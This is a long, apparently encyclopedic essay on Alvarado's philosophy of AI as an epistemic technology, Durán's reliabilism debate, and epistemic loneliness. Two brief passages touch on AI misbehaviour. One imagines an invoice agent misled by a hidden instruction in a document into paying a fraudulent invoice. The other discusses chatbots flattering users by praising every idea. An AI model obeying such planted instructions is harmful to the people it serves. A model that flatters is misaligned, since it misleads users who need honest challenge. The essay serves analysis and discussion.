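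The same criteria seem to apply to a lot of older software. A statistics package that fits a line to survey results is also designed for inquiry, works on data and makes predictions. Alvarado can accept this because he uses "AI" very broadly, to include the methods of data science. But the category then covers data analysis in general and is less useful for identifying what is distinctive about recent AI.

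It is harder to say whether AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as supplying information, are epistemic technologies. This paragraph extends Alvarado's test to them, and the conclusion is not his own. An agent might read a company's invoices, decide which are genuine and pay them. It meets the criterion of content because it works on data. It meets the criterion of operations only in part, because predicting which invoices are fraudulent is an epistemic operation but transferring money is not. It fails the criterion of context because the company did not install it for inquiry.

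One way to save the classification is to separate the model that makes predictions from the software that acts on them. The model would then be an epistemic part of a machine with another purpose. This is reasonable, but it limits the claim about trust, because the company needs to know that the agent will pay the right people as well as identify them correctly. Trust in the agent's knowledge would not cover the risk that it identifies every fraudulent invoice but still pays one because of a hidden instruction in the document.

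### The dispute over reliability

Epistemic trust in AI, if it is possible, needs justification. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft, looks for it in computational reliabilism, which he has extended from simulations to machine learning. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. Durán requires that the system tend to give right answers across an appropriate range of cases, not just that it have a good record.

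The alternative is to open the black box. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that this only moves the problem to whatever does the explaining. Suppose a second program draws a heat map meant to show which parts of a mole led the first program to call it cancerous. The doctor has an appealing picture, but no reason yet to think it shows how the first program works. The second program may be just as opaque and need explaining too.

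Durán sorts the evidence for reliability into three types of indicator:

- **Technical performance** includes error rates, validation against known cases, and the choice of data and architecture.
- **Computer-based scientific practice** concerns how well the system draws on accepted theories, concepts and expert knowledge.
- **Social construction of reliability** covers the debate, replication and other scrutiny through which communities accept or reject the results.

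Durán uses a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to show why the technical indicators are not enough. The network was meant to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Wu and Zhang used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that it would rank a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one about 95 percent of the time. Durán instead reads the score as about 95 percent of faces classified correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because it had no connection to any theory of crime and because facial features, such as the shape of the mouth, do not make someone a criminal.

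This makes Durán's view more demanding than a simple appeal to success, and Alvarado's objections must address that more demanding view. Alvarado (2024) raises three in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*. The final version of the paper appears directly after Durán's chapter in a 2026 volume that Durán edited with Giorgia Pozzi. Durán refers readers to it in a footnote but does not answer it there, so the replies below are reconstructed from his work.

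Alvarado's challenge about **warrant transmission** concerns how the indicators' credibility carries over to an algorithm and its results. It continues his 2019 argument with Symons that good reason to trust a method does not automatically extend to a technology derived from it. Durán (2025) discusses an example of this danger in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Engineers took guidance software that had worked in the Ariane 4 rocket and reused it in the Ariane 5. The new rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its horizontal velocity was too large for the software to store as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

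Durán can reply that reliability is always relative to conditions. In the 2025 article, he says that an indicator counts in a new setting only if the methods behind it are also reliable there. If a face-recognition system works until people start wearing masks, users should suspend their confidence until the masks come off or engineers fix the system. The advice is sensible, but in giving it Durán concedes much of the point, because someone has to show separately that the old evidence applies to the new case. With an opaque system, it may be hard to know which differences matter.

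Alvarado also argues that a system's internal features are indispensable to its reliability, whereas Durán looks for justification outside the algorithm. Durán's best reply is that internal features may make a program reliable without its users having to inspect them. Other reliabilist theories draw a similar distinction. Good eyesight depends on the retina, but people can justifiably believe what they see without knowing anything about retinas.

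That protects the ordinary user, but somebody still has to find out whether the program is reliable. One of Durán's examples is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals gave them more intensive care, so a doctor who relied on the rating to send them home could have killed them. Durán uses the case to show that technical and scientific indicators are not sufficient without social scrutiny. Yet Rich Caruana and colleagues discovered the problem through a more readable model trained on the same data, in which the rule about asthma was visible. Curtis Langlotz similarly says in Knowable Magazine that some knowledge of how a system works helps radiologists notice when it may be misleading them. Such cases make it doubtful that external evidence is always enough, though they do not show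 that every user needs to look inside the system.

The challenge about opacity of error goes back to the 2016 paper on Big Data. If people cannot tell how a program's mistakes are distributed, it is hard for them to say how reliable the program is. Durán's 2025 article deals with a related problem and responds to Paul Humphreys, not Alvarado. Humphreys held that one sufficiently serious error can destroy an algorithm's claim to reliability even if it hardly changes the error rate. For example, a screening program that makes one disastrous mistake in every 50,000 scans would still be right 99.998 percent of the time.

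Durán proposes several conditions for keeping or withdrawing confidence after such an error. The error may have been bad luck if it does not recur when someone reruns the program under similar conditions, but is probably systematic if it does. Users should also give up an indicator when a better one becomes available that would undermine their belief in the output. When the relevant indicator was missing, Durán gives more weight to scrutiny by the community, which may overrule the other indicators. His example is Kathryn, the patient whose pets' medicines probably raised her opioid score, and he says that doctors should have checked her history.

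These conditions help once somebody has noticed an error, but Alvarado's problem includes errors that nobody has noticed. Running a program twice on the same scan doesn't help if nobody knows the first answer was wrong. Durán accepts that checking every output would defeat the purpose of using algorithms, and suggests extra scrutiny for critical ones, such as a warning that a patient is misusing drugs. Staff can see such a warning and check it, but a scan with a missed tumour looks like any other clear scan, so the hospital would not know which ones to check. Random audits and long-term follow-up would catch some of these mistakes, but they are slow and expensive, so they only partly answer the problem for Durán.

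The two sides agree more about what doctors should do than their dispute suggests. Durán and Jongsma say that a reliable result is necessary but not sufficient to justify a physician's action, and that people must still deliberate about what is desirable. So even if computational reliabilism is correct, it does not support replacing radiologists on grounds of accuracy alone.

### Uses of the idea in 2025 and 2026

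Durán's 2025 article describes a change in forensic science that is relevant to Alvarado's definition, which the article does not discuss. Algorithms that once helped experts produce knowledge are increasingly treated as sources of knowledge themselves, especially where there is no DNA evidence. This fits the claim that AI is an epistemic technology, but the label should not reassure anyone, because a face-recognition program can meet all three criteria and still identify the wrong suspect.

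*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, raises a problem for Alvarado's view that trust in AI should be limited to epistemic trust. It argues that trust is not a single property, and that "Trustworthy AI" has no agreed definition because people with different worldviews also have different ideas of knowledge. Alvarado could reply that his claim is about which kind of trust is appropriate, not how people use the word. But if people disagree about what counts as knowledge, telling them to limit themselves to epistemic trust will not settle much.

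Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, adopt Alvarado's definition of AI as an epistemic technology. They argue that meaningful control therefore requires the people in charge to have relevant knowledge about the system as well as the ability to intervene in its operation.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio then go beyond Alvarado's definition by treating AI as part of a larger arrangement of people, rules and institutions. Control may be spread among developers, doctors, patients and the managers who decide whether doctors must use the system. They want the whole arrangement to respond to the reasons of the people involved, including patients whose accounts of their own pain might otherwise go unheard. This addition matters because a doctor may understand a risk score well and still have no control over the decision if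 the hospital requires her to follow it.

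## Loneliness, professional roles and public statements on AI, 2023–2026

Alvarado, whose work on epistemic technologies is about what people can learn with the help of machines, has more recently written about what people need from one another as knowers. In *What is Epistemic Loneliness?* (2024), he argues that some lonely people have plenty of company and affection and lack only someone with whom to create and share knowledge. The paper appeared in *Synthese* in 2025.

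### Epistemic loneliness

Alvarado first rules out some simpler explanations. Someone can enjoy a week alone in a cabin and then feel lonely at a crowded party, so isolation is neither necessary nor sufficient for loneliness. Another explanation is that lonely people lack recognition. Alvarado reads the philosopher Kieran Setiya as holding that people are lonely when they matter to nobody. Kaitlyn Creasy objected in a 2023 essay that a loving friend can affirm a person's worth and still not engage with what that person now cares about. One of her examples is a student who comes home after a transformative first year at college.

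In Alvarado's extension of the student's story, the town is so impressed by the student's new knowledge that it raises money for an endowed chair and a publication, and on weekends children and curious neighbours stop by the porch to ask questions. The student now has company, affection and recognition. Alvarado thinks the student could still be lonely, because nobody in town can test the student's ideas or add to them. Being admired as the town's one special person may even make the loneliness worse.

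The student lacks an epistemic partner. For Alvarado, an epistemic peer is someone who could engage with a subject at the level the conversation calls for, and a partner is a peer who is willing, able and actually engaged. A fellow expert who sits through dinner in silence is a peer but not a partner. On Alvarado's definition, people are epistemically lonely if and only if they are lonely because they lack the ability or opportunity for genuine exchanges of knowledge, lack epistemic partners, or both.

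The knowledge need not be academic. *What is Epistemic Loneliness?* also describes a farmer who has tended cattle and crops for almost half a century, moves to a big city, and finds nobody there who can talk about any of it. Another example is a remark about Doña Reina, who owned a shop in the Arcoiris neighbourhood of Ciudad Juárez and was rather vulgar behind the counter. Alvarado ranks possible listeners by how far they can engage with the remark:

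| Level | The listener |
|---|---|
| 0 | does not understand the words |
| 1 | knows neither Doña Reina nor the places mentioned |
| 2 | knows the places but not Doña Reina |
| 3 | knew Doña Reina, but not that she was vulgar |
| 4 | knew all of it and is happy to reminisce |
| 5 | knew all of it and has something to add |

A mismatch can make either person lonely. Someone with stories about the shop may feel alone among people who never saw it, and a newcomer may feel alone among old neighbours who did. Alvarado finds full partnership only at level 5, where two people can produce knowledge that neither had before.

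Alvarado considers the objection that loneliness has little to do with knowledge. A desperately lonely person may just want a good conversation, and an eloquent companion could provide one without knowing anything about the person's life or interests. Alvarado replies that even a very capable companion can keep changing the subject or solemnly analyse a joke, and the person will still feel alone.

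The reply shows that a companion's ability is not enough, but it doesn't show that knowledge is what the speaker is missing. Someone whose joke falls flat may just miss having a friend with the same sense of humour. Alvarado can call this epistemic because he counts gossip, songs and complicit smiles as knowledge-related, but on such a broad reading many disappointing conversations would qualify. He also distinguishes kinds of loneliness partly by what relieves them, which suggests a stricter test. The student's loneliness would not be epistemic if a visit from an affectionate brother who understands none of the student's ideas cured it.

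Alvarado also responds to an earlier, political account by Simple Rajrah, in the University of Oxford's *Developing a Framework of Epistemic Loneliness* (2021). Rajrah defines epistemic loneliness as what members of marginalised communities experience when others persistently devalue their knowledge. Alvarado accepts that such treatment can cause epistemic loneliness but denies that it defines the condition. This seems right, because the farmer can be lonely in the city without anyone having wronged him. But Rajrah's account better explains why some groups would suffer from it more than others.

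### Values and the limits of AI companionship

In *On Axiological Loneliness*, an unrevised manuscript, Alvarado calls his earlier analysis incomplete. He argues that when people complain that nobody understands them, they often mean that nobody shares their values. He calls this axiological loneliness (axiology is the study of values) and attributes it to lacking people with whom to form, exchange or affirm values.

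Alvarado imagines two diplomats from hostile countries. Each knows the other's laws, history and negotiating position thoroughly, and they enjoy each other's company so much that if one retired, the other would see no point in carrying on. But one is committed to the disappearance of the other's country. They are excellent epistemic partners, yet each can still be lonely with respect to the values that matter most to them. In another case, a pacifist's family and friends all come to support a war after a massacre of civilians.

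The two kinds of loneliness are harder to separate than the example of the diplomats suggests. In a footnote, Alvarado says that epistemic partners must share at least one value, because willingness to engage implies valuing the exchange. The diplomats both value rational persuasion. So the case shows that partners can disagree about their deepest commitments, but not that they can do without shared values.

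Alvarado wrote on Bluesky that AI, as an epistemic technology, may be able to address epistemic loneliness, "but only to a certain extent". According to the manuscript, AI might help epistemically lonely elderly people, but its role in axiological loneliness is unclear. A pacifist, for example, could discuss the ethics of war with a chatbot and still have nobody who shared her commitment to peace.

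Alvarado's definition of a partner suggests that chatbots can relieve even epistemic loneliness only to a limited extent. A chatbot can explain a poem and dispute a reader's interpretation of it, which is more than the student's neighbours could do. But partnership is mutual, so the chatbot would also have to be willing to engage and have its own epistemic life enriched by the exchange. Current chatbots probably do not meet this condition, though Alvarado does not rule out artificial partners in principle. He discusses only humans as a starting point and allows that the discussion might later extend to other beings.

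Flattery is a more practical obstacle. In a 2025 post about epistemic loneliness on a healthcare project's blog, Alvarado says that lonely people want someone who will challenge their beliefs and help them build new ones. A chatbot that praises every idea does neither. On Bluesky in June 2025, he suggested that chatbots learn this habit from their data, because people routinely call ordinary things "awesome" and "amazing". If so, better training might correct the habit, but it would not make the chatbot a willing partner.

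### Editor and association president

In November 2025 Alvarado publicised a call for papers for a special issue of *Global Philosophy*, the journal he edits, on friendship, care, parenting, mentorship and romance involving AI.

John Symons, Alvarado's doctoral supervisor, took over from Roberto Poli as editor of the journal *Axiomathes* and renamed it *Global Philosophy* about a year later, in 2023. In an editorial for the journal, Symons complained that American philosophy had become a national philosophy with its own local concerns, and that young philosophers advanced by pleasing a few specialists. He wanted a large general journal, with most of its board from outside the English-speaking world within a few years. He planned to reject unpromising papers quickly, but said he would rather risk publishing a bad paper than miss an important but flawed one.

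Alvarado had succeeded Symons by September 2024, when Global Philosophy reported a median time to first decision of 22 days. That figure fits Symons's aim of speed but does not show whether the journal had become more international.

In 2025 Alvarado was elected president of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP). The association grew out of American conferences that began in the 1980s, and it ratified its constitution in 2004. It held its 2024 conference at Alvarado's university, in Eugene, from 8 to 10 July. IACAP chose two award lecturers for that meeting: Corey Maley, who had served on Alvarado's dissertation committee, and Johannes Lenhard, a philosopher of simulation.

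The call for IACAP's 2026 conference went out under Alvarado's name. IACAP scheduled the conference for 15–17 July at the University of Kansas, where he earned his doctorate, with the university's Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics as host. Two of the conference's three special tracks, on automation in science and on the epistemology of machine learning, are close to Alvarado's own research. The third was on how philosophers should use large language models in their research and teaching.

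The association also gives two annual awards. In 2026, the Covey Award, for senior scholars, went to Gualtiero Piccinini of the University of Missouri (IACAP, *2026 Covey Award Winner*, 2026), and the Simon Award, for early-career scholars, went to Tom Sterkenburg of LMU Munich (IACAP, *2026 Simon Award Winner*). Early that year, Alvarado signed a call for Covey Award nominations as editor of the journal, president of IACAP and president of the Association for Philosophy and Computing.

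### Interviews and teaching

Alvarado regularly discusses AI with general audiences in Oregon. The University of Oregon's *CAS faculty discuss AI technology on radio program* (2023) describes a forum on the public radio station KLCC, where he compared AI to a hammer or a bulldozer, tools whose effects depend on how people use them. He also said that people tend to overestimate new technologies' short-term effects and underestimate their long-term ones.

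The hammer is an odd choice for Alvarado, because in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, published the same year, he used a hammer as his example of a tool not designed for inquiry. The two comparisons are compatible, since one is about responsibility for a tool's effects and the other is about its design. But a listener could easily conclude that AI is just another tool, a view the article argues against.

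At the forum, Alvarado also linked current worries about AI and writing to a long tradition, saying that Western thinkers have worried about writing and thinking for about 2,400 years. He mentioned the ancient concern that writing gets in the way of thought because people arrive at truth through conversation. This suggests that teachers could ask whether students who use chatbots still have to defend and revise their ideas in discussion with others.

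Alvarado discussed bias in AI on Oregon Public Broadcasting in February 2024. The interview appears in *Navigating the ethical challenges of artificial intelligence*, with an introduction by DiCarlo (2024). The programme opened with a study in which the image generator Stable Diffusion was asked for pictures of people from Australia, and all 50 it produced showed light-skinned people. The host, Dave Miller, asked whether more representative data would fix such systems. Alvarado said it would not, because bias can enter at several stages. Developers may collect an unrepresentative sample, sample the world accurately and reproduce its existing injustices, or introduce bias when they evaluate a system.

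Alvarado used face recognition as his example of evaluation bias. Suppose developers test a system on 900 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned faces, and it recognises 99 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second, for an overall score of 96.1 percent. A gain of one percentage point on light-skinned faces adds nine correct answers, as many as a gain of nine points on dark-skinned faces. Developers who care only about the overall score therefore have little reason to work on the group the system serves worst. Alvarado said that this bias does not come from the data set. That is true of the training data, but the test data in this example are unbalanced, and a more representative test would help.

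Alvarado also described a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was responding to the background. The wolves were usually standing in snow, so their pictures contained many pixels with similar values. He said that nobody would have guessed this, and that a program that ranks job applicants could likewise be relying on something as irrelevant as the software they used to write their applications.

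Miller then asked about a program that detects cancer earlier than doctors can. Alvarado again treated emergencies as a separate case, and added that medical science would learn less about diseases if it relied on answers nobody could explain. That would be a real loss, but it isn't inevitable, because researchers can investigate a pattern even if they don't know how the program found it.

Asked whether developers were thinking enough about these problems, Alvarado said, "I think they are now." He gave the example of his class of 150 students that term, almost 90 percent of them data science majors who were required to take it. The requirement ensures that future developers encounter the ethical questions, but their employers may not let them act on the answers.

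Alvarado also discussed education on KGW's Portland television programme *Experts discuss the promises and perils of AI, particularly in education* (2025), appearing with Jon Down, who leads an AI ethics council at the University of Portland. That September, in KLCC's *The ethics of AI* (2025), he and the Oregon computer scientist Phil Colbert discussed ethical and practical questions about AI in society.

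### Posts about AI

On Bluesky, Alvarado often criticises other critics of AI. In early 2026 he wrote that dogmatically judging AI by human and social standards makes it harder to understand what it can do, and therefore what harm it could cause. He compared this to dwelling on a jet fighter's limitations because it does not fly like a hummingbird. The comparison works well as a safety warning, since someone who noticed only that the jet cannot hover would overlook its missiles.

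The post objects to treating every difference from humans as a shortcoming. This is consistent with Alvarado's story of the wolves and huskies, which shows how differently machines and people process pictures, because he told it to explain what the program was doing. Some differences are shortcomings, since a program that identifies wolves by the snow will fail on pictures taken in summer.

In another post, Alvarado called "head in the sand" arguments mediocre, whatever one thinks of a technology, the motives behind it or the power dynamics of its adoption. He credited the phrase to Alan Turing, who used it for people who hoped that machines could not think because the consequences would be too dreadful. Turing's point was that dreading something is no evidence that it is impossible. This is a good reply to people who refuse to find out what AI can do, but not to someone who has studied a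 system carefully and refuses to use it because of how a company built it.

Alvarado looks to artists for an alternative to what he calls the "use or refuse" dichotomy. In October 2025 he encouraged people to download open-source models, retrain them on strange data and explore their glitches, which he likened to street art. He does not discuss regulation, catastrophic risk or alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) in any of these interviews or posts.

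In November 2025 Alvarado complained that philosophers of mind had entered the debate about AI with "outdated terms like 'consciousness'", and predicted years of unbearable argument. That month he also announced "Artifactual Epistemology and Environmental Intelligence", a response to the philosopher Sabina Leonelli. In it he suggests that people might call AI systems epistemic technologies instead of using the word "intelligence". In the 2024 radio interview he still described AI as having "numerical intelligence".

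Leonelli enjoyed the exchange but argued in a reply that the word is too important to give up, because it also describes how humans and other living things deal with the world. Alvarado's proposal would discourage people from assuming that a program thinks as they do, but his broad replacement term would not single out modern AI.
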